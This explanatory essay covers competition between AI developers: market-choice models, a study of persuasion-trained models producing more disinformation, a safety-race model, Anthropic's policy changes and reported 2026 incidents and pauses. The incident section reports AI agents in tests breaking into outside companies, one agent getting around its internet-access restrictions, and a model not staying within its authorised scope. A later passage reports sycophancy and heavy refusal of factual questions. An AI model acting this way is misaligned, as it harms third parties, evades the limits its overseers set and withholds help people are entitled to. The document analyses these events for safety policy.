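Many companies that offer AI services choose from models that others have built. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyses a market where each platform chooses one model and users go to the platform that suits them best. A platform's payoff is the share of users it wins multiplied by the quality they receive.

In one of their examples, two platforms compete for two equally large groups of users. Suppose one group wants drawings and the other wants photographs. The table gives each model's quality scores. The scores for the two existing models are from the paper, and those for the possible entrants are invented for illustration.

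| | Drawings | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Existing model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Possible entrant: all-rounder | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Possible entrant: photograph specialist | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 |

Wei and colleagues show that adding a model can lower the average quality users get. In one example, two platforms choose between two models. Each platform chooses a different model and serves a different group, so users get an average quality of (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. When a third model is added, both platforms choose it, and the average falls to 0.84.

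The all-rounder in the table would have this effect. If both platforms offer it, each gets a payoff of half of 0.84, or 0.42. A platform that went back to model 2 would win only the people who want photographs, for a payoff of 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. So both keep the all-rounder, and the people who want photographs get 0.76 instead of 0.80. Users as a whole are worse off, even though the new model is better on average than either existing one.

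The photograph specialist would help users, although its average is much lower. One platform would choose it and the other would choose model 1, so users would get (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. A new model helps most if it does well for users whom the existing models serve badly, and if there are enough of those users for a platform to gain by choosing it. When one group is much larger than the rest, even a small advantage with that group can lead every platform to choose the same model.

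### Training models to win an audience

Users in these models can judge what they are getting, at least on average. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience sees only a persuasive message. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

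For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who chose the message they preferred, and the model then trained on the winner. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new cases per task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

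| | Wins against the original | Harmful content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

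The largest increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 189%, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. One of these posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. Populist language in campaign statements, which El and Zou also count as harmful, rose by about three percentage points for Qwen and two for Llama.

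El and Zou count any figure that isn't in the source text as disinformation, so some of those figures could be true. The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education, income and place of residence rather than with short biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

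In a test that supports the gain in persuasiveness, real people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But deception can explain little of this preference, because training increased the number of Llama's pitches that contained misrepresentations by only about three in 1,024. Most of the gain probably came from style or emphasis. The participants also couldn't check the descriptions against the products. Real customers can return a product that isn't as described, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish invented claims.

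The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. Each model learned from choices between two of its own messages, and no rival responded to it. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train a model the same way.

### Why the results differ

The studies reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about users and providers.

| | What users can judge | What providers gain from | Who can lose out |
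|---|---|---|---|
| Collina and colleagues | How much each system helps them on average | What the user does | Everyone, if providers share a bias |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Which provider is right for them | Winning users | Minorities too small to be worth serving |
| Einav and Rosenfeld | Which firm is right for them | Winning users | People no firm finds worth serving |
| Wei and colleagues | Which platform suits them best | Winning users and serving them well | Groups that an all-rounder serves less well |
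| El and Zou | How appealing a message is | Winning the audience's choice | People who believe a false message |

Collina and colleagues model a user with a single set of aims, so competition in their model can't favour one group of users over another. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, providers have no hidden agenda but benefit from neglecting people whose needs are unusual. Providers in a real market could both have hidden agendas and benefit from neglecting these people.

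How providers are rewarded can matter as much as how their biases differ. In the example where one company sponsors both medical systems, suppose a provider also earns 4 points if the doctor chooses its system, and she picks at random when the systems are equally accurate. If both systems always recommend drug A, each provider expects 17 + 2 = 19 points, since each has a half chance of being chosen. A provider that switches to honest advice gets 16 + 4 = 20. Its rival then gets 16, but can raise that to 18 by becoming honest too. The doctor gets the right advice even though both providers have the same bias and the convex-hull condition fails.

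This works only because she can measure accuracy. If she chose the system with the most convincing explanations, the same 4 points would reward persuasion, and even a provider with the opposite bias might not win her over with honest advice. A doctor can learn within days whether a painkiller worked, but could need decades to learn whether a drug prevented heart attacks.

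## Rivalry between frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026

AI developers compete to build more capable models and to win users. A developer that spends an extra month on safety may finish after its rivals, so each has a reason to do less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

### Trading safety for speed

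In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and is otherwise safe, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

A team gets 1 point if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins with a safe AI, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. Another number, *µ*, sets how much capability matters. When *µ* is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that skipping precautions rarely changes the winner.

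Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

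and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300 points if both choose a safety level of 60%. A team that cuts its safety to 59% wins about 51% of the time and expects 0.301. Its rival has the same incentive, so each has reason to keep cutting until both reach 50%. Each then expects 0.25 points, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. The chance of disaster is 50%, and with five teams it would be 80%.

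Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses these formulas with *e* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *µ* = 10 | Five teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
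| Everyone knows everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

More information usually raises the danger too. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*, capped at 1. When *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 30%. With five teams, the top two tend to be closer together, so the leader takes fewer precautions. In this model, teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are never less safe than better-informed teams. But when enmity and *µ* are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only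 their own.

Lower enmity always helps. In the first example, halving *e* to 0.5 removes the risk completely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study one way to lower enmity: companies promise in advance to share extreme profits, so that losing the race matters less.

In the model, the race ends as soon as one team wins. Real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from failures. They also answer to customers, courts and governments. A developer in fourth place can still cause harm.

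### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with ones that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
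|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

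The first promise resembles the race model with known capabilities, in which a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows. But none of the three promises requires a delay when rivals are close behind and one of them is careless. That situation could easily arise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

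Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new version, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

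The race model gives some support to acting alone. In the example with a 50% chance of disaster, suppose one team binds itself to a safety level of 90% and its rival knows this. The rival is then more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster, and its best reply is to raise its own safety from 50% to about 75%. The chance of disaster falls to about 20%. Even the careful team benefits, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25. If the careful team left the race, its rival would have no reason to cut safety.

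Whether this applies to real companies depends mostly on why rivals are careless. One developer's restraint should make rivals more careful if they cut precautions for fear of losing, but it only lets them take the lead if they cut precautions because they think the danger is small. Anthropic's argument fits the second case. The calculation also leaves out what Anthropic says it would lose by falling behind, such as the ability to study the most advanced models.

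### Incidents during safety tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. About 500 stayed out, but the rest attacked anyway. All the agents were OpenAI's, so their number increased the scale of the attack without adding the independent judgement that another developer's model might have brought.

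Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe ones have occurred across the industry. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta's and Google's models each entered outside systems during tests with the same partner, the security company Irregular. If the setup of those tests was the cause, having two separate developers gave no protection, because both relied on Irregular for testing.

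Having several developers also means there are more places where something can go wrong, and unlike models in a vote, developers can't overrule one another's mistakes. If each of five developers had a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year, and the incidents were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the incidents all came from one shared cause, the chance would be 10%, but that cause would affect all five developers at once and leave no sound model to switch to.

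If five developers each judge separately whether a risky training run is safe, the most optimistic of them goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it could let the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone.

### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering training, testing and other uses of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported the same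 month that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Small-scale research continued, and the company plans to wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by January.

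OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work without waiting for a promise from every rival, which is more than the simplest version of the race model predicts. One likely reason is that developers in the model get no warning before the final outcome, whereas OpenAI had just seen its agents attack another company. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop after a visible failure of its own, but weaker evidence that one would stop because of a danger that hasn't yet shown itself. Anthropic's delay is a better example of the second case, but it is short.

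Anthropic's delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October, and because false statements there carry legal risk, the post accepts that the company moved something. Its complaint is that Anthropic gave up little in the short run by delaying. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models and describe their aim as moderating the pace rather than stopping.

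An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research may go ahead during that time. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

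Suppose a developer trains a new frontier model every four months and immediately puts each one to work on its successor. Waiting 14 days first would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because staff and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

### Checks by rivals and by outsiders

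Rival developers can find faults in one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall in simulated situations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. All the models from both companies except o3 tended to some degree to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them, but declined to answer difficult factual questions up to 70% of the time.

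A company is probably testing fairly if it reports that a rival's models did as well as its own or better. But the exercise was a limited check. Each company knew its own models much better than the other's, so the results were not exact comparisons, and both had relaxed some safeguards for the tests. The models were already on the market, so a bad result could not delay their release, and participation was voluntary.

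Amodei's September essay proposed *embedded evaluators* as a more permanent measure. These are outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether a company follows its own safety practices and can examine the training process as well as the finished model. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in a similar role. Anthropic immediately committed to the idea, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

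Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies usually then became more interested in the practices. This may well work for commitments like embedded evaluators, which don't in themselves slow a company down. A company gives up more by matching a delay. thezvi's critical review, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that tries to raise others' standards by staying at the frontier also gives them a faster rival to keep up with, a tension Amodei acknowledges.

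Thezvi reports that the companies give evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and in November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR also investigated OpenAI's agents, so its opinion may come to matter at several companies. Sharing an evaluator makes the companies' safety easier to compare, but anything METR overlooks could go unnoticed at all of them.

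Companies that agree to slow down need to know that nobody is cheating, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Embedded evaluators might also help here, since they could confirm that a company is keeping its promises without telling competitors how capable its models are.

### Agreeing to slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses when two developers would voluntarily slow down. In its model, each developer chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from not at all to full speed, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. A disaster harms both, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced developer is ahead of safety research.

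If the danger is low enough, both developers race indefinitely. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. A developer that expects its rival to wait does best to wait too, but if it expects the rival to race, it would lose the lead by stopping, and the danger would remain. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing more likely but never rules out a race. Public commitments could therefore matter even when nobody can enforce them, because they change what rivals expect of one another.

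*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites results that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, and that dividing a fixed amount of money, staff and computing power among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Racing also tends to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so a race can hide the information that an agreement would need.

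When one developer pauses, its customers can switch to a rival's model, so the pause harms society less than it would under a monopoly. But the developer loses revenue from the customers who switch, which makes pausing expensive.

A law can remove that penalty by binding everyone. In the two-team example, a rule that holds both teams to a safety level of 90% cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10% and raises each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.45. This may partly explain why a developer would ask for regulation of its own industry. Amodei's November proposals would require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Authorities could block training or release if a model failed to meet safety standards that rise with its capabilities. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies would remain liable for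 harm caused by carelessness.

Voluntary agreements are quicker but weaker. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei writes that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the reported measures concern how each company supervises itself rather than how fast it may develop AI. The accord could still make rivals' precautions easier to compare if the auditors publish their findings.

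Governments are also competing over AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Trump as rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes China's *Global Times* calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips, which would give US companies more time to be careful. The restrictions could also increase what the race model calls enmity, making it harder to persuade China to slow down as well. The US and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.
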